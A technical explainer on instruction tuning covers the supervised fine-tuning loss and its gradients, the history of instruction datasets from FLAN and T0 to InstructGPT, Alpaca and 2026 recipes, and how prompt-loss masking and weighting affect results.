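# Instruction tuning: supervised fine-tuning, its loss functions, adapters and preference optimisation

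## What is instruction tuning, and what does the training step do?

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to carry out requests rather than just continue text. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens of ordinary text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because its training favoured whatever text was likely to come next, and a question is not always followed by an answer. The simplest remedy is to collect requests with good responses and train the model to predict the responses.

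### What a base model does with a request

To produce text, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. The process is the same whether the input is a request, a news article or a recipe. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy, a reasonable continuation if the text is a quiz sheet. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe two more failures from early work with GPT. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced an English sentence in which the small dog crossed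 the road.

Base models do sometimes answer questions. In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) attribute this to the many pages in the training text where answers follow questions, such as lists of frequently asked questions. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good base model gives a high probability to "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin". A user can therefore get an answer from a base model by writing the request as the start of a page that would normally continue with the answer.

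Even then, the model may keep going after it has answered. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of an encyclopaedia entry about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model that had gone through several kinds of further training, replied to the same words with two sentences on Bush and his terms of office. The base model already had the fact but lacked the habit of giving only the answer.

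### Prompts, responses and the chat template

Each instruction-tuning example pairs a prompt, which is the request, with the response the model should learn to give. Before training, software writes both into a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. Lambert lists three traditional roles, which are system, user and assistant. The system message holds standing instructions from the developer. When someone later asks the trained model a question, the software puts it in the same layout and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

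The tuned model still predicts the next token, but it now treats the layout as a sign that an answer comes next and then ends. It learns to end the answer because the marker that closes the assistant's turn is normally one of the tokens it is trained to predict. A small exercise that comes with Lambert's book shows this change. It trains OLMo 2 1B, a base model with about a billion weights, on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 examples written by people, and prints the model's output for the same few prompts every 50 updates. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. A few hundred updates later, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

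### The loss

Training on example responses is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Given a prompt x and an example response of n tokens, the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the response's tokens, each based on the prompt and the response tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore describe the model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Over a whole answer, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

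The SFT loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write it as a sum over the response tokens, averaged over the examples in the dataset. For one example it is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

with natural logarithms. This is the negative log-likelihood, which many authors call cross-entropy. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to it, and a token's share grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Some implementations divide by the number of tokens, which changes the scale.

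Pretraining, the first long stage on ordinary text, uses the same formula. Jurafsky and Martin explain that fine-tuning is called "supervised" because every instruction in the data comes with a response that somebody has put forward as correct. Most SFT programs also leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, and the updates are gentler. For the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, Lambert reports that pretraining used batches of 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens each and a peak learning rate (the multiplier on every update) of 0.0003, while fine-tuning used 256 prompts per batch and a peak learning rate of 0.00001.

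When the program computes p₃, it gives the model the first two tokens of the demonstrated response, even if the model would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing, which Jurafsky and Martin define as always giving the model the correct history instead of its own best guess from the previous step.

### What the loss does to each logit

A model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the logit of token k. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33,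 0.15 and 0.08.

Now put the softmax into the loss for a single token. If y is the demonstrated token, then

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and two short derivatives give the gradient, as *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) works out step by step. The term −z_y contributes −1 to the demonstrated token's logit and nothing to the others. The logarithm of the sum contributes pₖ to the logit of each token k. The gradient is thus p_y − 1 for the demonstrated token and pₖ for every other. Training moves against the gradient, so the demonstrated token's logit gets an upward push of 1 − p_y, and every other logit gets a downward push equal to its own probability. The pushes add up to zero.

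*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four tokens of probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the third being the demonstrated token. The pushes on their logits are −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. If the logits were free to move and the step size were 1, the probabilities after one step would be about 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. The demonstrated token more than doubles in probability, and its most likely rival loses the most. The calculation is the same whether that rival was a mistake or an equally good way to put the answer.

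In a longer response, the loss can vary widely from token to token. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Loss (−log p) | Share of total loss | Upward push on its logit (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 85% | 0.99 |

The least probable token accounts for 85% of the loss, and the push on its logit is almost ten times the push on the most probable token's logit. As a token's probability approaches zero, its loss keeps growing, but the push levels off because it can never exceed 1. If the third probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, that token's loss would double to 9.21, while the push would rise only from 0.99 to 0.9999.

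Whether this emphasis is good depends on why the token was improbable. Xie and colleagues point out that the model may lack knowledge that the example could teach, the token may be one of many acceptable choices, or it may be noise. The standard loss treats these cases alike, which motivates methods that give each token its own weight.

Training changes the logits indirectly, by adjusting the weights, the billions of stored numbers that produce them. The program works backwards through the network from the desired changes in the logits to calculate how each weight should change, adds up these changes over all tokens in the batch, and takes a small step in the combined direction. Because every prediction uses the same weights, a step that makes one answer more likely also shifts predictions for prompts that are not in the data. This allows a model to learn to follow instructions in general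 from thousands of examples, but it also means fine-tuning can disturb abilities that nobody meant to change.

### How far the model moves, and on whose text

Researchers often need to know how far training has moved a policy, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

summed over all tokens v. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. In the four-token example, the divergence of the distribution after the step from the one before it is about 0.14. For a whole model, the comparison is with a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. Some training methods add this divergence to the loss as a penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. Plain SFT has no such term.

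The source of the training text matters as well as the loss. Zhao and colleagues call learning off-policy when the text comes from anywhere other than the current model, such as human writers, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Ordinary SFT is off-policy because its dataset is fixed in advance. Learning is on-policy when the current model generates the text and is trained using feedback on it. Lambert notes that work on preferences uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include text the model produced just before preference training began.

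Together with teacher forcing, this creates a gap between training and use known as exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any errors. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SFT therefore gives the model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that small errors accumulate as the text gets longer.

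These arguments rest on the form of the training, but an experiment also bears on them. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) kept the SFT loss and changed the source of the training text, aiming to shorten a model's written reasoning without making its answers worse. When the current model generated fresh text throughout training, its reasoning quickly became shorter and its accuracy held. When the method used a fixed dataset instead, the reasoning shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially. So "SFT" names a loss, which does not by itself determine whether training is on-policy or off-policy.

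The result comes from a task on which the model could already produce good examples of what it was to learn, unlike a base model that responds to questions with more questions. Zhao and colleagues observe that off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably generate on its own, which is a good reason to begin with demonstrations from outside the model.

### The usual order of training

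Pretraining comes first, then SFT, then preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert traces how the proportions have changed. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for a reward model (a network that learns to score responses from human comparisons), and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning against that reward model. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and a final round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had SFT on over 100,000 worked solutions, a long run of reinforcement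 learning, SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes start with a shared round of SFT and train separate specialist models from the result. They then combine the specialists' skills in one final model by training it on its own output with guidance from the specialists.

The meaning of "instruction tuning" varies. Li and colleagues, Lambert, and Jurafsky and Martin all use it for SFT alone. Lambert and Jurafsky and Martin call the whole sequence after pretraining "post-training". Others use "instruction tuning" for any training that makes a model follow requests. Model names tend to fit this wider sense. InstructGPT's behaviour, for example, comes from reinforcement learning as well as SFT. Here "instruction tuning" has the wider sense, which includes preference optimisation, and "SFT" always means training on example responses.

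## What did the first instruction-tuning studies do, and how have the training data changed?

In 2021, the usual way to get a base model to perform a task was few-shot prompting, or putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting, which only describes the task, worked much less well. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion weights, did far worse without examples at reading comprehension, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The first instruction-tuning researchers tried to close this gap by training a model on many tasks described in words, then testing it on a kind of task it had not been trained on.

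### Old datasets rewritten as instructions

Researchers already had many datasets for individual language tasks, so nobody needed to write new answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each, all wording the task differently. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. If a dataset paired film reviews with a verdict, for example, a reversed template asked for a review. They trained a Google base model with 137 billion weights on the mixture for 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens, and named the result FLAN.

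Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of the training data so that the test tasks were new. The model tested on inference was also trained without paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it even beat GPT-3 with examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning helped little where the task already looked like ordinary text to continue. On seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

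To test whether training on many tasks could have produced these gains without instructions, the team trained one model on inputs and outputs alone, and another with only the task and dataset name before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first comparison is a little unfair because that model was trained without instructions but tested with them. However, the second model did badly even when the test prompts used dataset names.

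### Did small models get worse?

In the same paper, the team repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights. Tuning raised the scores of the two largest on held-out tasks but lowered those of the three smallest, a result that later researchers disputed. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's whole capacity.

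A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found gains in models of 11 billion and 3 billion weights. They drew the training data for their model, T0, from a similar pool of 62 datasets, but held out four types of task from a single model. The 11-billion-weight version matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

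Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that their base model, Google's T5, has a separate part for reading the input and began its pretraining by filling in missing stretches of text. The second is that their prompts were more varied, because 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote them and were encouraged to be creative. One prompt has a Quora administrator asking whether two questions are similar enough to merge. In an experiment that supports the second explanation, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and made the score less sensitive to wording on 7 of the 11. In the FLAN study, adding templates had almost no effect.

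Later results mostly support the T0 team. Meta's LLaMA 7B has no separate part for reading the input and is about the size of the largest model that got worse in the FLAN experiment. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned it on a mixture of seven datasets, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.5 to 44.8. The gain shrank steadily as the models got larger, to half a point at 65 billion weights. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that even a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model kept improving on open-ended requests as its training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 examples. Size alone therefore cannot explain FLAN's result, and the base models and templates probably mattered too.

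### More tasks or more examples?

FLAN's scores on held-out tasks rose as the team added task clusters to the training data, with no sign of levelling off, which encouraged others to collect more tasks. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task had a definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of right and wrong answers. They trained T5 on 757 of the tasks and tested the resulting model, Tk-Instruct, on 119 unseen English ones. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

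Tk-Instruct, with 11 billion weights, scored 62.0, compared with 52.1 for InstructGPT and 45.0 for GPT-3. A model trained directly on the test tasks reached 74.3. T0 scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of its untuned base. Wang and colleagues suspected that the style of T0's training prompts differed too much from their own. If so, what a model learns from instructions depends a good deal on how they are worded.

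They also varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by roughly the same number of points, but using more than 64 examples per task brought no improvement. Training on more tasks could also make up for using a smaller model. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-weight T5 trained on 128.

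Google's Flan 2022 collection combined FLAN, T0's prompts, Super-NaturalInstructions and some new material into 1,836 tasks with about 15 million examples. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models of five sizes on sets ranging from 8 tasks to the full collection. Scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, again rose by a similar amount each time the number of tasks doubled, and only the smallest model's score peaked before the full collection was used. Scores on tasks that were in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly. Training on the collection also improved Google's much larger PaLM models, by an average of 9.4% across tasks according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models.

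The number of tasks alone is a poor guide to performance, however. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-weight T5 on four collections and measured zero-shot MMLU. The model scored 50.3 after training on Flan 2022, 46.1 on an expanded version of T0's collection, 41.4 on the original FLAN, and 35.6 on Super-NaturalInstructions, even though the last has about 25 times as many tasks as FLAN. Much of Flan 2022's lead came from the make-up of its data, and its score fell to 41.7 without the reversed tasks. Training on prompts with worked examples also helped, even when the test prompts had none.

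### InstructGPT: answers to the requests people send

All these collections reused tasks that researchers had designed to be easy to score. OpenAI instead drew on requests that customers were already typing into its website. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to such requests and to some prompts of their own. The SFT set had about 13,000 training prompts (Lambert's round figure is 10,000). In a related sample of customer prompts, 46% asked for a piece of writing and 11% for ideas, while only 3.5% were classification tasks.

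The team trained GPT-3 on these answers for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on examples kept out of training got worse after the first pass, so 16 was far too many by the usual measure, but human ratings kept improving. A model can evidently get worse at predicting the exact words of a reference answer while its own answers get better.

InstructGPT's best-known results are for models that had been through reinforcement learning as well as SFT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and preferred even a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3. The supervised model did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt, but worse than the final model. Labellers preferred the final model's answers to the supervised model's about 73% of the time. SFT therefore accounts for a clear part of the improvement,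 and reinforcement learning for another large part.

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned two GPT-3 models on about a million examples each, one from the FLAN collection and the other from T0. Labellers preferred their answers to the supervised model's only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively, although the supervised model had learned from a tiny fraction as many examples. The supervised model had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. Tk-Instruct had a similar advantage when it beat InstructGPT on research tasks. The two comparisons suggest that tuning helps most with requests that resemble the training data.

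### Letting a model write the data

Hiring people to write answers is expensive, and OpenAI did not release its data. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had a base model, GPT-3, generate its own training set, starting from 175 tasks written by hand. A program showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two generated in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continued the list. GPT-3 then produced an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it produced the label first and then a matching input, because inputs written first were skewed towards one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, most of the sentences it wrote were correct. The program discarded instructions that were too similar to earlier ones.

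This yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that only 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% were sound in every part. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its zero-shot score on the Super-NaturalInstructions test from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

The size of that jump is somewhat misleading, because GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on the same tasks in the earlier study, when the prompt included a definition and two examples. Without examples in the prompt, the untuned model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer and then stop, which even flawed training examples can teach.

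More data of this kind soon stopped helping much. In human ratings on 252 new requests, improvement almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, and in 2023 a project called LIMA used only 1,000 hand-picked examples. Improving the answers helped more. When the Self-Instruct team kept the prompts but took new answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, the tuned GPT-3 improved by 10%.

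Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, had text-davinci-003 write the instructions as well. Starting from the same 175 tasks, they generated 52,000 examples for less than $500, then tuned LLaMA 7B in three hours for less than $100. Training a model on the output of a stronger one is a form of distillation. In a blind comparison, the project's five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They warned that the test was limited and that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

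### Twelve datasets on one base model

By mid-2023 there were many open datasets, and some developers claimed that their models matched ChatGPT, based on a few tests. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on each of twelve datasets and then on mixtures of them. The table shows eight of the twelve and the best mixture, which has about 490,000 examples. The open-ended score is the percentage of 805 requests on which GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to one from text-davinci-003. The average also includes a sixth test, of general reasoning.

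| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Examples | MMLU | School maths | Questions in 11 languages | Coding | Open-ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Existing datasets | 96,913 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| Flan 2022 (sample) | Existing datasets | 100,000 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
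| Chain-of-thought | Existing datasets, with reasoning written by people | 100,000 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers and other people | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
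| ShareGPT | Various models, answering real users | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Mixture of seven | People and OpenAI models | 490,694 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

No single dataset was best on every test. Among the individual datasets, Flan 2022 scored highest on MMLU, the chain-of-thought data on maths and general reasoning, Super-NaturalInstructions on the multilingual questions, GPT4-Alpaca on coding, and ShareGPT on open-ended requests. The mixture had the highest average but came first on only two of the six tests. Tuning on GPT4-Alpaca nearly halved the score on the multilingual questions, and tuning on six of the twelve datasets lowered the maths score, probably because those six contain few examples of step-by-step working.

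Models tuned on recycled research tasks again did poorly on open-ended requests. The Flan 2022 sample gave the best MMLU score in the table but the worst open-ended one. Alpaca's data also did poorly. GPT-4 preferred a 7-billion-weight model tuned on them to text-davinci-003 in only 21% of comparisons, whereas the students' own test had found a near tie. GPT-4's preferences are suspect, though, because the win rate across the tuned models had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer, and Alpaca's training answers are short. The GPT-4 test therefore probably exaggerates the gap, although the students' test was too small to establish parity.

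### Reasoning traces, tool calls and stronger teachers

Alpaca's answers average about 65 tokens, so the dataset contains about 3.4 million response tokens. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, uses 27 billion response tokens in its SFT stage, roughly 8,000 times as many. These make up 61% of the text, and the rest is system messages, user turns and tool results. An example can be up to 120,000 tokens long, the length of a book.

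Much of this length comes from reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. In other examples, a model reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a search engine, receives the result and reasons again, often many times. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a recipe from the chip company Nvidia, covers tool use and software engineering as well as maths, science, creative writing, role-play and safety. The system prompt lists the available tools. The developers pack examples into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and get the best results after about one and a half passes through the data, compared with sixteen for InstructGPT.

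Most responses of documented origin in these recipes come from stronger models. Among the sources for *Rufus-Air*, one tool-use collection has responses from Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and another has responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. All these teachers have public weights, whereas Alpaca's teacher was a closed model from OpenAI, whose terms forbade using its output to build competitors. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the same practice for models of around 32 billion weights, trained on collections such as s1K and OpenThoughts. Training often cuts reasoning traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, so the longest can lose their endings.

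Developers differ over how much of the reasoning to keep. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained from the same base model and the same mix of data. The developers deleted all reasoning from the data for the first model and kept only conversations that included reasoning for the second. The French company Mistral mixes short and long reasoning in *Ministral 3* (2026), after filtering out examples where the reasoning repeats itself or switches language unnecessarily.

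Some of the data now also come from reinforcement learning. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes running preliminary rounds of reinforcement learning and adding the successful solutions, which a model had found by trial and error, to the SFT set.

Fine-tuning a small model on long traces can still work badly. After ordinary SFT, the 3-billion-weight version of Ministral 3 was wordy and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. To fix this, Mistral trained it to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only raising the probability of the one token in the example. This made its answers shorter and the reinforcement learning that followed more stable.

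## Should the loss count the prompt as well as the response?

Most SFT programs leave the prompt tokens out of the loss. Developers usually justify this with an argument instead of an experiment, but three studies from 2024 and 2025 tested the alternatives.

### The usual mask

A loss mask gives each token a number mₜ, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not. For an example of T tokens, prompt included, the loss is

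L = −(m₁ log p₁ + m₂ log p₂ + … + m_T log p_T)

The usual mask sets m to 0 for every prompt token, so the loss doesn't train the model to predict the prompt's own words. Training can still change how the model processes prompts, because the probability of each response token depends on the prompt.

According to the manual for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a popular open training program, the loss calculation skips any position the program labels −100. If the data come as separate prompts and responses, the program masks the prompts by default. If they come as whole chats, it counts every token unless the user chooses to limit the loss to the assistant's messages. Two people with the same examples in different file formats could therefore train with different losses without noticing.

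In a chat with several turns, the later prompts include the assistant's earlier answers, so the developer also has to decide whether the loss should count those answers. Wang and colleagues counted all of them in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, so a conversation with four answers trains the model on all four at once, each based on the conversation up to that point. When a model uses tools, the loss normally excludes the tools' output as well as the prompt. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images with tools, counts the written reasoning and the tool calls but not what the tools return.

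Some recent recipes count only the last answer. *MusaCoder* (2026) trains a model to write low-level code for graphics chips, using records in which a model writes a program, receives an error message and tries again. Counting every turn would teach the model to write the failed programs too. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue in the voice of a given persona, also counts only the final turn and uses the persona's biography and the earlier dialogue as context. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, the model that answers directly learns from every assistant turn, while the model that reasons first learns only from the last turn and its reasoning. To get more training from each conversation, the developers turn it into up to five examples, each ending at a different answer.

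*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for leaving the prompt out of the loss. A model should learn to answer requests, so training it to write them wastes part of the gradient, and it may also memorise the prompts. Both reasons are plausible, but a base model learns a great deal from predicting text of every kind, so predicting requests may also teach it something useful.

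### Long answers and short answers

After masking, the program has to combine the remaining token losses into one number. Suppose a batch has a 900-token response with an average loss of 0.5 per token, and a 100-token response with an average loss of 2. Averaging over all tokens gives (900 × 0.5 + 100 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.65, with 90% of the weight on the long response. Averaging within each response first, then across the two responses, gives (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25. Each response then has half the weight, so a token in the short response counts nine times as much as one in the long response.

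*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for images and text, uses a formula that covers both rules and the cases between them. It weights each response in proportion to n^α, where n is the response's number of counted tokens.

| Rule | α | Weight of the 900-token response | Weight of the 100-token response | Batch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Square root of length | ½ | 75% | 25% | 0.875 |
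| Average over examples | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.25 |

The developers average over tokens when training on shorter sequences and switch to the square root for sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, so that a few very long examples do not dominate the loss.

In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia found that a single stage of SFT left the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers then split the stage in two, averaging the loss over tokens in the first part and over conversations in the second. The model regained the lost ability and kept its reasoning ability. The second part also used longer sequences and added long-context data, so the change in averaging may not explain the whole recovery. *MusTBench* (2026) trains models to answer questions about music, with answers that range from a single letter to a paragraph. It averages the loss within each answer and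 then also gives every type of question equal weight.

A programming error can also change the rule. When a batch is too large for memory, the program processes it in pieces, a technique called gradient accumulation. If it averages the loss within each piece and then averages the results, every piece has equal weight, however many tokens it contains. With one example per piece, the loss in the calculation above rises from 0.65 to 1.25 with no change in the settings. *Tulu 3* (2024) traced a problem of this kind to the widely used Transformers library and avoided it by summing the token losses instead of averaging them. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the error came from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every piece has the same number of tokens. In SFT it affects almost every update, and fixing it gave a measurable improvement.

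Even a correct average gives each token more weight in a batch with fewer tokens. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) compensate for this when training the Polish model Bielik by scaling the learning rate with the square root of the number of tokens in the batch, so four times as many tokens double the learning rate. But the size of the loss is a poor guide to the size of the update, as *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out. The usual optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so halving every loss in a training run would barely change the steps AdamW takes. The updates depend mainly on how much some tokens count relative to others.

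### A small weight on the prompt

The loss can also give prompt tokens a weight between 0 and 1. Until January 2024, OpenAI let customers of its fine-tuning service set this prompt loss weight, which defaulted to 0.01, and told them it could stabilise training when responses were short. OpenAI then removed the setting without a public explanation. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) found no earlier study of whether the weight helped, so they tested it in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*.

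Huerta-Enochian and Ko repeated the Alpaca experiment with two base models (LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B), three datasets and ten prompt weights from 0 to 1. They tested each of the 60 resulting models on 13 benchmarks. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and a cleaned version of it, have responses several times as long as their prompts. The researchers made the third from the cleaned version by changing every example whose response was longer than its prompt, so that the new prompt showed the model the old response and asked it to work out the request. Prompts in this third dataset average 179 tokens and responses 15, so with a prompt weight of 1, about 92% of the tokens counted in the loss are prompt tokens, compared with 11% in the cleaned version.

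The prompt weight had no significant effect on the two datasets with long responses. On the inverted dataset, the combined score rose and then fell as the weight increased, and a fitted curve peaked at 0.24. That peak falls between the best weights for different kinds of benchmark. On four multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, the best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1 and raised scores by less than two points. On two tests of longer answers, the best weight was near 1 and raised scores by around twenty points. The six translation benchmarks showed no clear pattern.

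The twenty-point gain is not very surprising, because the prompts in the inverted dataset contain the long answers from the original dataset, so counting prompt tokens trains the model to write those answers. With the prompts masked, it learns only to write short guesses at requests. A dataset whose long prompts were legal contracts or web pages might give no such gain. This explanation applies less to the small benefit on short-answer tests, because giving prompt tokens a large weight, which trains the model most on the prompts, made those scores worse.

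The results contradicted OpenAI's explanation, since small prompt weights made the training loss more erratic. Huerta-Enochian and Ko suggest two other mechanisms. Small prompt weights kept the tuned model's parameters closer to the base model's, and prompt weights above about 0.1 reduced how closely the model reproduced its training answers. Four standard ways to limit overfitting, including dropout (switching off random parts of the network), gave lower combined scores than a well-chosen prompt weight. However, every run used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary by chance.

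### Counting the whole prompt

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave prompt tokens full weight in the loss and left out only the fixed tokens of the chat template, a method it calls instruction modelling. The main experiments tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets and compared the results with those from ordinary masking on 18 conventional benchmarks and three tests of open-ended answers.

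Instruction modelling raised the average conventional score on all seven datasets, by between 0.5 and 2.5 points. Six of the seven models trained this way still scored below the untuned base model's 49.3, so counting the prompt mostly reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to existing abilities. On AlpacaEval, the 805-request comparison with text-davinci-003, the win rate rose on six datasets. The largest relative gain, which Shi and colleagues describe as over 100%, was from 4.4% to 9.8%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, two of the seven models got worse.

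Counting the prompt in the loss helped more when prompts were long and responses short. It helped little on the Tülu 2 mixture, whose prompts are about half as long as its responses. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, Shi and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from Tülu 2, keeping prompts about ten times as long as responses. Counting the prompt helped more in the smaller samples.

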